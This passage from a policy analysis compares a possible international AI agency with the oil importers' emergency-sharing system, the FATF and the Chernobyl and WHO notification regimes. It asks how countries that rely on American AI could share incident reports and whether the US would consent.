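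Members promised to keep emergency reserves of oil, to cut consumption in a crisis and to share supplies with whichever member was worst hit. Under an unusual rule meant to prevent delay, the emergency measures would start if the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen by 7 per cent, unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. Norway, which was becoming an oil exporter, joined only on special terms that left it free to decide whether to share its oil. France joined in 1992.

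The IPS Journal commentary cites the agency and the Financial Action Task Force as proof that governments can move quickly. The G7 founded the task force in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. The task force reviews how well countries apply its standards and publicly names those that do badly, which makes banks wary of dealing with them.

### What this means for an AI body

Two of the shocks led to agreements that included the government whose conduct had caused alarm. The Soviet Union supported the Chernobyl treaties, and China accepted the health rules that followed SARS. The oil importers and the sponsors of the Tallinn centre instead built bodies to cope with problems outsiders had caused, and did not need the outsiders' consent.

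An AI agency could gain the right to inspect American or Chinese developers only if their governments consented. A General Assembly majority could set up a UN office without US support, much as it approved the scientific panel's members over US opposition. But it could not oblige the United States to report incidents or make a company open its records.

Countries that mainly use other countries' AI could organize as the oil importers did. The 32 states that endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call could agree to share every incident report they receive and to lend one another specialists. They could also adopt Macron's idea and deny market access to companies that hide incidents. The OECD could house the group, and the EU's reporting rules would give it reports to share from the start if the EU were allowed to pass them on.

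The comparison is weaker because the oil importers had the United States on their side and had oil to share. Countries that depend on American AI have no reserve to fall back on if the US government cuts off access, as it briefly did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. They would also have to expect retaliation. According to the IPS Journal commentary, the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum tax for large companies unravelled after Trump withdrew from it.

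A narrow task might make American consent easier to get, but the precedents are mixed. The United States has belonged to the Chernobyl notification treaty since 1988, even though the treaty covers private plants. In 2025 it rejected the changes to WHO's rules, citing sovereignty. An AI notification treaty would resemble the nuclear treaty more than the WHO rules. Washington would have a stronger reason to want one if a Chinese company's AI agent broke into American systems and no word came through the bilateral channel.
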